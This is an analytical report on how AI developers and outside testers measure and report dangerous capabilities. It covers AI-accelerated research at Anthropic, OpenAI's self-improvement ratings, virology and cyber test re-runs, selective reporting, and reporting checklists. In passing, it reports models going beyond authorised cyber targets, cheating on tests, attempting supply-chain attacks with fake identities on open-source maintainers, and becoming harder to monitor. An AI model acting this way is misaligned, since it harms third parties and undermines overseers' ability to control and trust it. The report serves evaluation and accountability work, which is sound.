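METR spent 11 weeks examining this question at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but considered that share very uncertain.

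The estimate depends on which models it includes. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it was 1.5 or more in Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the later report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR added results from unreleased models. From public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

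METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The choice of baseline period affects any comparison of how much companies have sped up. Suppose two developers both gain 20 index points a year, but one used to gain 10 and the other 14. The first has doubled its pace and the second has increased its pace by about 43%, although both now improve at the same rate.

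Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because individual productivity is not the same as company progress. Even if the answers were accurate, a 12-fold gain on 45% of the work that limits progress would make the whole only about 1.7 times as fast, because the remaining 55% would take as long as before.

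METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey had a small sample, coarse questions and framing problems, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Outsiders can't check the November estimate in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The redactions also mean that a rival could not easily repeat the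 measurement on itself.

### Two different thresholds

In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High level for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released that did so. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 5.5 that it found no sustained doubling of its development pace attributable to AI. It would be easy to conclude that OpenAI's model is closer to automating AI research, but the companies were answering different questions:

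| | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold describes | How much a model can help researchers | How fast the company's AI research advances |
| Main numerical evidence | Five tests of research and engineering tasks | Growth of an index of benchmark scores |
| Point of comparison | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Anthropic's own earlier pace |
| Verdict | High level met | Threshold not met |

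Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Such a model could still fall well short of doubling the company's overall pace if experiments have to wait for computing power, or if researchers take just as long to decide what to try. Anthropic could therefore correctly report that a model has not reached Anthropic's threshold, even if the model meets OpenAI's definition.

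Conversely, a company's pace might double because many employees start using an existing model, without any change in what the model can do. A model could also meet Anthropic's threshold by being able to fully automate the company's AI research. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for something similar, so Anthropic's threshold does not correspond neatly to either of OpenAI's levels.

Anthropic's judgment was also a close call and changed quickly. In its report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.88 times, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that using the model internally did not double the pace of research. thezvi objected that 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data gave a factor of 2 or more, so Anthropic could not rule out a doubling.

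The objection's success depends partly on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. If only AI's part counts, and that part is 80%, as METR estimates, total progress has to reach 2.25 times the old pace before AI alone accounts for a doubling. That is near the top of Anthropic's range, so on that reading Anthropic's belief was reasonable, though METR's estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter. The objection also depends on the standard of proof. If Anthropic had acted before the risk was confirmed, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in biology, it would have treated the threshold as met.

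The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. OpenAI, by contrast, based its High rating on the abilities of a model it had already tested. By late November, both companies had therefore met a threshold for AI research.

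thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, scored almost the same on Epoch AI's original index, which applies one method to every company's models. The index measures general capability, so it can't show which model is better at AI research, but the close scores make it less likely that the different verdicts reflect a large difference between the models. thezvi also raises the possibility that some of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from catching up with OpenAI, whose models used to lead the index. In that case, Anthropic could have doubled its pace and still only drawn level.

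## Independent re-runs of the same tests

An outside organisation can re-run a test to check the score that a developer published for one model. The model's ability is the same in both runs, so this check provides evidence about the developer's testing. The organisation can also test several developers' models and rank them, which helps compare the models because the same people tested them all under the same conditions.

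### Two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The Virology Capabilities Test provides one of the few close checks on a developer's own result. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%. The same report gives SecureBio's result as 53.5% in the strongest configuration SecureBio reported.

The two organisations may not have used the same questions, since OpenAI counted 350 and SecureBio had counted 322 in April. Suppose SecureBio used those 322 again, and OpenAI used them plus 28 others. Sol would then have answered about 194 questions correctly in OpenAI's run and 172 in SecureBio's. For the extra questions to explain the whole gap, Sol would have had to answer 22 of the 28 correctly (79%). That is possible only if those questions were much easier than the rest.

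The model versions probably matched fairly well. SecureBio had several checkpoints of Sol and reported results for the one that represented the launch candidate and for a version with safeguards off. OpenAI doesn't say which of the two scored 53.5% on the virology test, but it was probably the launch candidate without the Codex harness. SecureBio reports in its summary that Sol without Codex scored about 54% on that test, 60% on its molecular biology test and 68% on World-Class Bio, and OpenAI lists SecureBio's strongest results on the same tests as 53.5%, 60.0% and 68.3%. This suggests that Codex, a harness built for coding, did not help with virology questions.

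Safeguards are unlikely to explain much of the gap either. OpenAI's content filters were off during SecureBio's tests, so only the model's own refusals could have lowered its score. GPT-5.5 refused none of the virology questions when SecureBio tested it in April, although Sol may have behaved differently.

Anyone who repeats the test now also has to check which version of Sol they are using, because a change in score could come from using a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* introduced a new version under the same name, while the July version remained in use in some products.

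### Whether two points mean anything

Chance could explain some or all of the gap. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio gave a margin of ±0.3 points on the virology test, based on at least ten runs. If that is a standard error over exactly ten runs, a single run would typically differ from the average by about 1 point (0.3 × √10). A single run by OpenAI could then differ from SecureBio's average by up to about 2 points at the 95% level, which is about the size of the gap. Chance would be a less likely explanation if OpenAI also averaged many runs, but its description of the test doesn't include the number of runs.

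Reporting only the best of several results also tends to raise a score. OpenAI tested Sol at several levels of reasoning effort and reported the highest score. If five levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1 point, the highest would be about 1.2 points too high on average. Selecting SecureBio's strongest configuration has the same effect, so the two biases may partly cancel out when the scores are compared.

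The gap makes no practical difference to OpenAI's safety decision, because both scores are more than 22 points above the indicative threshold of 31%. It is also reassuring that OpenAI reported the higher score, since a developer that wanted its model to look less dangerous would probably report a lower score than an outside tester.

But both scores could be too low, because a re-run is less likely to find mistakes that both testers make. Although SecureBio chose its own methods, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from Sol. If OpenAI had overlooked a better approach, SecureBio might have overlooked it too, and the two scores would still agree.

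One tester's scores for a model can also change by more than this, as SecureBio's did for GPT-5.5. In April, SecureBio measured 53.2% ± 0.6 for a pre-release checkpoint on World-Class Bio, a set of 96 written-answer questions on rare expert knowledge. OpenAI's July report lists SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 on this test as 59.7%. Excluding the 4.9% of responses in which the checkpoint refused to answer would raise its score by at most 2.7 points, so refusals can't explain the whole 6.5-point rise. The released model may have been better than the checkpoint, or SecureBio may have changed its setup. Sol scored 68.3%, which is about 9 points above the later GPT-5.5 score and 15 above the earlier one.

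### Other pairs of scores

OpenAI's models account for most of the pairs on the virology test:

| Model | OpenAI's score | SecureBio's score | Difference | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | 43.8% | +15 points | OpenAI used the single-answer format |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 53.5% | +2.0 points | Possibly 28 extra questions |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals wrong | 55.8% | 57.8% | −2.0 points | SecureBio excludes refusals |
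| GPT-6 Astra, refusals excluded | 60.2% | 57.8% | +2.4 points | SecureBio tested a pre-release version |

OpenAI's and SecureBio's scores are within about 2.5 points of each other when the format is the same. The much larger gap for o3 comes from the difference in format.

SecureBio's and Google's scores for Google's models can't be compared directly because they come from different versions of the test. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% on the multiple-response version, but Google's own score is for the single-answer version.

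Anthropic has used the multiple-response version since Claude Opus 4, so its scores should be easier to check. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that collects scores on the virology test, lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 43% for Opus 4.1. Its entries for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match SecureBio's results after rounding, but it's less clear who measured the Claude scores. If Anthropic did, they aren't an independent check. If SecureBio did, they could be compared with Anthropic's own figures, provided the model versions and the treatment of refusals matched.

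According to TakeoverBench, Anthropic describes the test as shared among the major developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The developers and SecureBio could therefore create many more pairs without writing new questions, by publishing their scores with the test version and settings.

### Several developers under one set of conditions

In its 2025 comparison, SecureBio ran models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the virology test. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and ranked at the 81st percentile. With 322 shared questions, the 6.2-point gap is probably larger than chance alone would produce. The difference in percentiles looks larger because many experts had similar scores.

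*Introducing SecureBio's 'Trends in Biology' AI Benchmarks Dashboard* extends this work to nine companies and more than three years of models. SecureBio runs every model through one standard pipeline with identical configurations, and the dashboard covers more than a dozen measures. SecureBio also combines the results into a single biology index, using the same method as Epoch AI's index of general capability. The index is convenient for tracking progress, but two models with the same score could have quite different strengths, so the individual tests are more useful for judging a particular risk.

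This kind of comparison doesn't always need special access. A single researcher ran 27 models from the major AI companies on eight sets of biology questions for *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, including the text-only part of the virology test. The best score on that part rose more than fourfold over three years, and o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. Question sets are cheap to run this way, but tests involving long cyber attacks cost far more, and the models are more likely to refuse them.

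The US government has begun to develop its own chemistry tests. DualChem is the first test from a partnership between the data company Scale AI and NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts prepared 600 questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67%.

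With 600 questions, a 17-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it more likely that the gap reflects a real difference in knowledge. But the published figures don't rank the models by name, so readers can't use them to check any developer's report. Few developers would have a matching score anyway; OpenAI, for example, reported no separate chemical tests for Astra.

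DualChem also measures how models respond to risk. FedScoop reports that models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use, and that their judgements of severity often differed from the experts'. These results describe the models' behaviour and are separate from the accuracy scores.

In SecureBio's tests, Sol did better on knowledge than on safeguards. It scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested on three of four knowledge tests, but after its limited release it refused only 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refused more than 90%. The tracker published by the AI security company Gray Swan mainly measures safeguards and agent behavior rather than dangerous capabilities, so a poor result there is not evidence that a model has more knowledge about weapons.

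### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

One way to test models under the same conditions is to use identical configurations, as SecureBio's dashboard does. This prevents the tester from working harder on one company's model than on another's, but the shared harness may suit some models better than others.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* instead reports the success rate of the best of several harnesses on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of attacks on real products. Trying several harnesses is closer to what a determined attacker would do. However, the score tends to rise with the number tried, so a fair comparison needs a similar number for each model.

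Irregular also compared Sol with the older GPT-5.5. Both models found the most severe flaws in the evaluation, and the average cost of a successful attack was about the same or slightly higher with Sol. Running both on the same challenges showed that GPT-5.5 already had the most worrying abilities. A developer's report that gave only Sol's successes could make those abilities look new.

The UK AI Security Institute can also compare models on its simulated network attacks, where Sol succeeded seven times and GPT-5.5 twice. Comparing them with Claude Opus 5 would require the same network and token budget. Even then, the ranking could depend on the size of that budget, because the institute thought Opus 5 would probably do better with more tokens.

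### Whether the order of models changes

Developers' own reports and same-condition tests can be compared in only a few cases:

| Models and test | Scores in developers' reports | Scores under one tester's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3, virology | Tied at 59% | o3 ahead by 9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, virology | Astra ahead by 0.3 points | Astra ahead by 4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Astra ahead by 69.7 points | Astra ahead by 32.5 points |

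The order never reverses, but the size of the lead changes a lot. On the virology test, much of the change in Astra's score comes from refusals. If Sol refused almost nothing, excluding Astra's refusals from OpenAI's results would give Astra a lead of 4.7 points, close to the 4.3 points SecureBio found.

The table can't show how often independent tests change the rankings between companies. Two of its three rows compare OpenAI's models with each other, and the third, ARC-AGI-3, tests general reasoning rather than a dangerous capability. Astra's lead on that test was also so large that halving it did not change the order. Models with closer scores, such as Sol and Claude Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, would be more likely to change places.

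### How often scores diverge on general benchmarks

There are far more re-runs of general benchmarks than of dangerous-capability tests, so they give a better idea of how much testers disagree. By June 2026, Reuel and colleagues had collected 5,079 results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The developer and an outside organisation had both reported scores for only 12 of these models:

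| Who reported a score on MMLU-Pro | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside organisations only | 383 | 95.5% |
| The developer only | 6 | 1.5% |
| Both | 12 | 3.0% |

Two or more organisations had reported scores for 166 of the models, and Reuel and colleagues found that sources diverged by more than their 5% threshold on 6 of these, or under 4%. Across all benchmarks, they found divergence in 94 of 181 groups (about 52%), but those groups include only cases in which several organisations reported the same metric. Among all the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, they found divergence in only 7.2%, presumably because many of those pairs had no scores on a common metric to compare.

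The counts don't show that developers' scores fail half of all checks, because in many cases the two scores come from different outside testers. They also don't separate cases where the developer's score was higher from cases where it was lower, a distinction needed to detect bias.

Some disagreements are very large. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Reuel and colleagues found MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two testers may not have run the same one.

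Mistakes in matching names could produce other false disagreements. Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that their software had correctly identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors were independent and equally common throughout the collection, all three names would be right for about two thirds of results. The errors could also hide real disagreements if the software treated one benchmark as two.

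The developer is the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. For cyber and autonomy tests, independent results would be most useful on agentic benchmarks, where the harness, budget and time limit can change a score most.

### Access, time and permission to publish

An outside tester can check a model before release only if its developer agrees. For METR's evaluation of Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version with safeguards turned off, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. This is unusually good access. The guide should make weak elicitation less likely, but METR could also inherit any shortcomings in the setup OpenAI recommends.

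METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR still published unflattering findings about how often Sol cheated, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for anything else to be changed or removed.

Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 checkpoints from April 2 to April 9. A week is enough to repeat a question set many times, but it leaves less time to improve a harness for long tasks. Three of SecureBio's experts also spent about 22 hours in total talking to the models. These conversations can reveal problems that a test misses, but they don't produce a score that another tester could easily reproduce.

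Testers also get different access to different models. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's content filters off, while its earlier refusal results for GPT-5.4 included the effect of safety classifiers. SecureBio therefore drew no clear conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful requests once released. Both models came from the same company. The problem is worse when a tester compares a model it received from one developer with a model it can only reach through another developer's public service.

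Strict safeguards can keep a developer out of a comparison. IQuestLab's *UBio ARCK*, a biology leaderboard, lists no Claude models because they refused a substantial share of the questions. Omitting them avoids presenting refusals as ignorance, but it leaves readers without an independent ranking for Anthropic's models. A company that blocks more biology questions could therefore have less outside evidence about what its models know. To be ranked, Anthropic would have to give the testers a version without safeguards.

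## Telling slanted reporting from ordinary inconsistency

Outside testers have re-run only a few dangerous-capability tests. For most results, readers have to judge a developer's testing from the documents it publishes. Four checks need nothing else:

1. Does the developer use the same settings for a test in its launch announcement, where high scores sell, and in its safety report?
2. When it departs from a test's standard method, do the changes mostly lower the score?
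3. Do its settings change between releases without a stated reason?
4. Does it choose comparison models that make the new model look good?

Any of these signs can have a harmless cause, but they are more worrying when one developer shows several and all of them make its models look safer.

### Launch announcements and safety reports

OpenAI published its announcement and its safety report for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Both documents give the same cyber scores for ExploitBench and SRE-Bench, and both describe ExploitGym runs without a time limit. There is no sign that OpenAI used a stronger setup for the results it showed customers than for its safety assessment.

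OpenAI's safety report and announcement differ more in their caveats than in their numbers. In the safety report, OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the ExploitBench score. In the announcement, it mentions that concern only briefly, well below the headline result. It also lists SEC-bench Pro scores in the announcement, 85.4% for Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without noting there that it had replaced the public grader.

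The announcement is more selective about how the model behaves. It highlights a test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol did so 48% of the time. The security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that the announcement left out less flattering findings by independent testers. In their simulations, Astra tried to attack the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. OpenAI included those findings in the safety report, and the announcement admits that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. The announcement is selective marketing, but it doesn't understate a dangerous capability.

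In biology the check can't be run at all, because the announcement includes none of the tests that OpenAI ties to its risk levels.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 with record scores in coding and office work, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's safety work 13 days later. The delay is less serious because Google had at first given access only to vetted cyber defenders.

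### Departures from the standard method

For Astra, OpenAI changed the standard method of at least four public tests:

| Test | OpenAI's change | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | No six-hour limit | Slightly higher |
| SEC-bench Pro | An AI reviewer added to the grading | Higher |
| ProtocolQA | Written answers instead of multiple choice | Lower |
| PostTrainBench | Five hours instead of ten | Probably lower |

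Two changes raise the score and two lower it, so there is no overall tilt. But both increases are in cyber security, where high scores help sell the model, and both decreases are in biology and AI research. If each change were equally likely to go either way, this exact pattern would appear one time in 16, and a reader who looks for patterns after seeing the data will find some by luck. The changes also have ordinary explanations. OpenAI reported the grading problem to the benchmark's maintainer, and it compares ProtocolQA scores with those of experts on the written version, so the harder format doesn't by itself make the model look worse than the experts.

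Showing a consistent direction would take a longer list of changes. Six independent changes would all point the same way by chance about 3% of the time, but at least five of the six would do so about 22% of the time.

Some earlier departures clearly lowered scores. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that developers were substantially underestimating their models' capabilities. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same part, a difference ten times as large as the one Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why.

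He also pointed to the number of attempts models were given at each task. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models one attempt at AI research tasks, although Anthropic had once planned to allow ten. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test in this area. It later recalculated the result to allow for several attempts, and the score rose to about 0.72.

All of these cases suggest understatement, but Stein-Perlman called his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked, because developers had published too little for a systematic analysis. These examples are good evidence that under-elicitation happens, though they can't show how common it is or whether overstatement is just as common.

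### Changes between releases

OpenAI explained most of the changes it made to its cyber tests between July and September 2026, including the new ExploitBench metric and the updated ExploitGym. A dated change log lists later corrections.

Other changes have no obvious explanation, such as the apparently weaker computer for the AAV capsid test and the higher expert baseline for virology. Both would make a model look less dangerous, but neither changed a risk rating, given the published results.

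Stein-Perlman found a clearer failure at Anthropic. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its LAB-Bench test was saturated and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. When it reported on the Claude 4 models, it said they were below the threshold on that test, but didn't mention its earlier view or explain why the result now mattered.

This omission made the newer models look safer, but it probably had little practical effect. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections anyway, so the only decision the result could have helped justify was the one not to give Claude Sonnet 4 the same protections. Anthropic did not say which of its tests that decision depended on.

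### Comparison models

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Patience (2026) warned that some scores listed under Claude Fable, the public model, in OpenAI's launch table come from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Futurum says it works with many technology companies, including some discussed in the analysis.

In a footnote, OpenAI confirms the substitution for two tests, ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro. Patience calls both cyber tests, but OpenAI lists ScreenSpot-Pro under computer use, so the point applies to only one cyber test.

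On that test, the substitution probably works against OpenAI. Like Mythos, Astra ran without production safeguards, so Mythos is the fairer comparison. With Mythos's result in the Fable 5.1 column, Claude scores 30.4%, almost the same as Sol, and Astra leads by 12 points. The public version of Fable would presumably have refused many of the tasks, which would probably have made that lead look much larger. Customers could still misread the table, because neither company sells these versions to the general public.

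The ExploitBench row is more open to criticism. OpenAI compared Astra with Claude Opus 5 and left the Fable columns blank. Anthropic has reported 78% for Mythos 5, which would reduce Astra's lead over the best Claude model from 30 points to 22. OpenAI may have had a good reason to omit that score, but it used Mythos scores in the next row.

OpenAI did not limit its comparisons to tests that Astra wins. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it lists 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Fable 5.1. Patience also names the coding test DeepSWE as one where Fable 5.1 leads, but OpenAI's table has Astra ahead by 74.1% to 67.4%.

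In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google switched comparison models for Gemini 4 Argon. This complaint is more serious because it concerns a safety report. His summary of the report partly supports it. He quotes a comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash for resistance to malicious instructions, but describes one with Gemini 3.1 Pro for forbidden content. These passages don't show whether Argon would have lost to the other model in either case, so the claim about Google's motive rests on his interpretation.

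Google had no obvious single predecessor to compare Argon with. Gemini 3.8 Flash was newer but belongs to a lighter product line, and 3.1 Pro was older but closer in kind. Having a choice can still distort the results a great deal. Suppose Argon has an 80% chance of beating each older model on each measure, and all the results are independent. If Google picks one older model in advance, Argon has about an 11% chance of winning on all of ten measures (0.8¹⁰). If Google can choose a different older model for each measure, picking one that Argon beats whenever possible, Argon's chance of winning rises to 96% on each measure and about 66% on all ten. Google could remove the doubt by publishing both older models' scores on every measure.

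The same choice of settings can help a rival's results in one respect and hurt them in another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Fable ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Astra at the "xhigh" setting. Maximum effort should raise Fable's score, but it also makes Fable look more expensive.

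The two scores also cover different tasks. Astra's covers all 122, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that triggered a fallback model. If Fable scored 60% on the 113, its score on the full set would be between 55.6% and 63.0%. The missing tasks could then reduce Astra's lead by up to about 3 points, but not reverse it.

### Whether the results support the claims of safety

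Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that developers published strong results and then concluded that their models were not too dangerous, without explaining how the conclusion followed.

OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturated. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known threats, but it didn't explain why o3 fell short of that or what result would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in Claude Opus 4, but it reported that the model did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three of its simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed.

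This complaint is about how strongly a high score indicates real harm, not about whether the scores are slanted. A company that wanted to hide a biological danger would be unlikely to publish results above the experts'. Tests rarely require a model to keep track of a large project over a long period, so one can argue that developers are right to set very high thresholds. The laboratory trial in which AI help had no significant effect on novices somewhat supports this argument. But a developer that relies on the argument needs to say so, and to state in advance what result it would consider dangerous. Stein-Perlman thought this would be easy for companies, whereas better elicitation would take more resources.

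The companies came closest to replying when they changed their later reports. Google began publishing longer risk assessments. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk and an exploratory approach to misalignment. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation, external testing and deliberate underperformance. Google's conclusions also became more cautious. It had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities, but did not give the same assurance for Argon.

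OpenAI now gives a threshold for each of its new Critical-level biology tests and explains how it chose the number. Its reporting on AI research tests is less complete. OpenAI says that Astra's 78.05% on debugging research experiments was below the indicative threshold for High, but the accompanying text doesn't state that threshold. Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High.

Developers also rely more on holistic assessments, in which they run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. thezvi, who describes this trend, thinks the approach can work in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. Outsiders now know much more about what the tests found, but often still can't tell which result would have changed the decision.

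### Evidence against a slant towards safety

OpenAI has rated its own models Critical in cyber security and High in biology and AI self-improvement. A company determined to hide danger would avoid such ratings, because they bring restrictions. The cyber rating is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, since great hacking skill also impresses customers. OpenAI also assigned it after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so a low rating would have been hard to defend. The High rating in biology helps sales less, but OpenAI has given it to every recent flagship model, and repeating it has little downside for the company.

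Outside results fit the cyber rating. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error gave both Astra models more initial access than the institute intended. That makes the test imperfect support for the Critical rating, but it separates the models at the same point as OpenAI's ratings.

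OpenAI also adopted SecureBio's harder scoring for the virology test. This is good evidence against slanted reporting because the experts took the same version of the test, so readers can see that OpenAI's models are far ahead of them. Without that matching baseline, the harder scoring would prove little, because it lowers a model's score, and a company that wanted to look safe might welcome that. OpenAI also gave up some control by following a method that an outside organisation had designed.

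OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which seems to go against its interest because it moved Astra above the indicative threshold on the tacit-knowledge test. But this didn't change how OpenAI treated the model, which it was already treating as High. The same choice would be stronger evidence of unslanted reporting if a developer made it for a model that was near a threshold but had not yet crossed it.

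The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to judge. OpenAI's own tests for the High level showed a slight decline, while the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements, according to thezvi. Under-elicitation by OpenAI would produce this pattern. But the tests measure different skills, the model may have held back, and SecureBio found a mix of gains and losses. OpenAI also included Sequitur's less reassuring result in its report.

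### Intent and direction

No comparison so far has shown that a developer meant to understate a dangerous capability, or that developers' reported scores are consistently biased in one direction. Proving intent would require evidence of what the developer knew when it chose its settings, such as internal messages or records of unpublished runs.

Cross-testing, in which developers test each other's models, could help reveal a consistent bias. OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in 2025, mainly for safety behaviour. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that Anthropic admitted its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially on tasks with external tools. A tester can therefore favour its own models without meaning to. Even so, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models.

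## Reporting checklists

Medical journals also used to publish reports of randomised trials that left out details readers needed to judge the results. In these trials, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, which stops a doctor from steering healthier patients towards the new drug, but the reports often didn't explain how the researchers had done the assignment. In 1996 a group of trial researchers and journal editors published CONSORT, a list of details that every report of a randomised trial should include.

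TRIPOD, a reporting checklist published in 2015, covers clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. Papers on these models often left out how the researchers had handled missing data, or even the full formula others would need to check the model.

Both groups chose their items by reviewing earlier research, surveying experts and holding a meeting to settle the list. For the 2025 edition of CONSORT, 317 people took part in three rounds of surveys before 30 experts met. Both lists have versions for AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for trials of AI systems, including one on reporting the version of the algorithm. TRIPOD+AI replaced the original TRIPOD list with 27 items that cover machine learning as well as older statistical methods.

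Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, and many require authors to submit a completed checklist with their paper, though editors don't always check it. A 2012 Cochrane review found that trials in endorsing journals were reported more completely on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. The evidence for TRIPOD is weaker. A comparison of 70 articles in leading medical journals found that authors reported about three quarters of the items both before and after TRIPOD was published.

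A trial report can also look complete and still be selective. In the COMPare project, researchers checked 67 trials in five leading journals against the plans the trial teams had registered in advance. Only nine reported their outcomes as planned, although all five journals endorsed CONSORT. The researchers could detect the changes only because the original plans were on record.

### The STREAM standard

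McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a precedent for STREAM, their standard for reports on chemical and biological question sets. Three of them drafted criteria separately, starting from a checklist that one of the team had used on earlier model reports. They merged the drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

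| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a model report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The type of attacker, a sample question, the score that would rule a danger in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, changes to the test maker's method |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, the prompts and tools |
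| Performance | 3 | The average or maximum score, the margin of error, results under other settings |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored, or why there is no human baseline |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, any notable disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, a test marked by people needs no description of an automated grader, and a test with a human baseline needs no explanation for the lack of one. For a test with one type of grader and a human baseline, 23 criteria apply.

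On each criterion, a developer earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a stricter one. For example, giving a margin of error earns half a point, and also giving the number of runs earns the full point. For elicitation, a list of methods earns half a point, but the full point requires much more detail, including limits on time or tokens.

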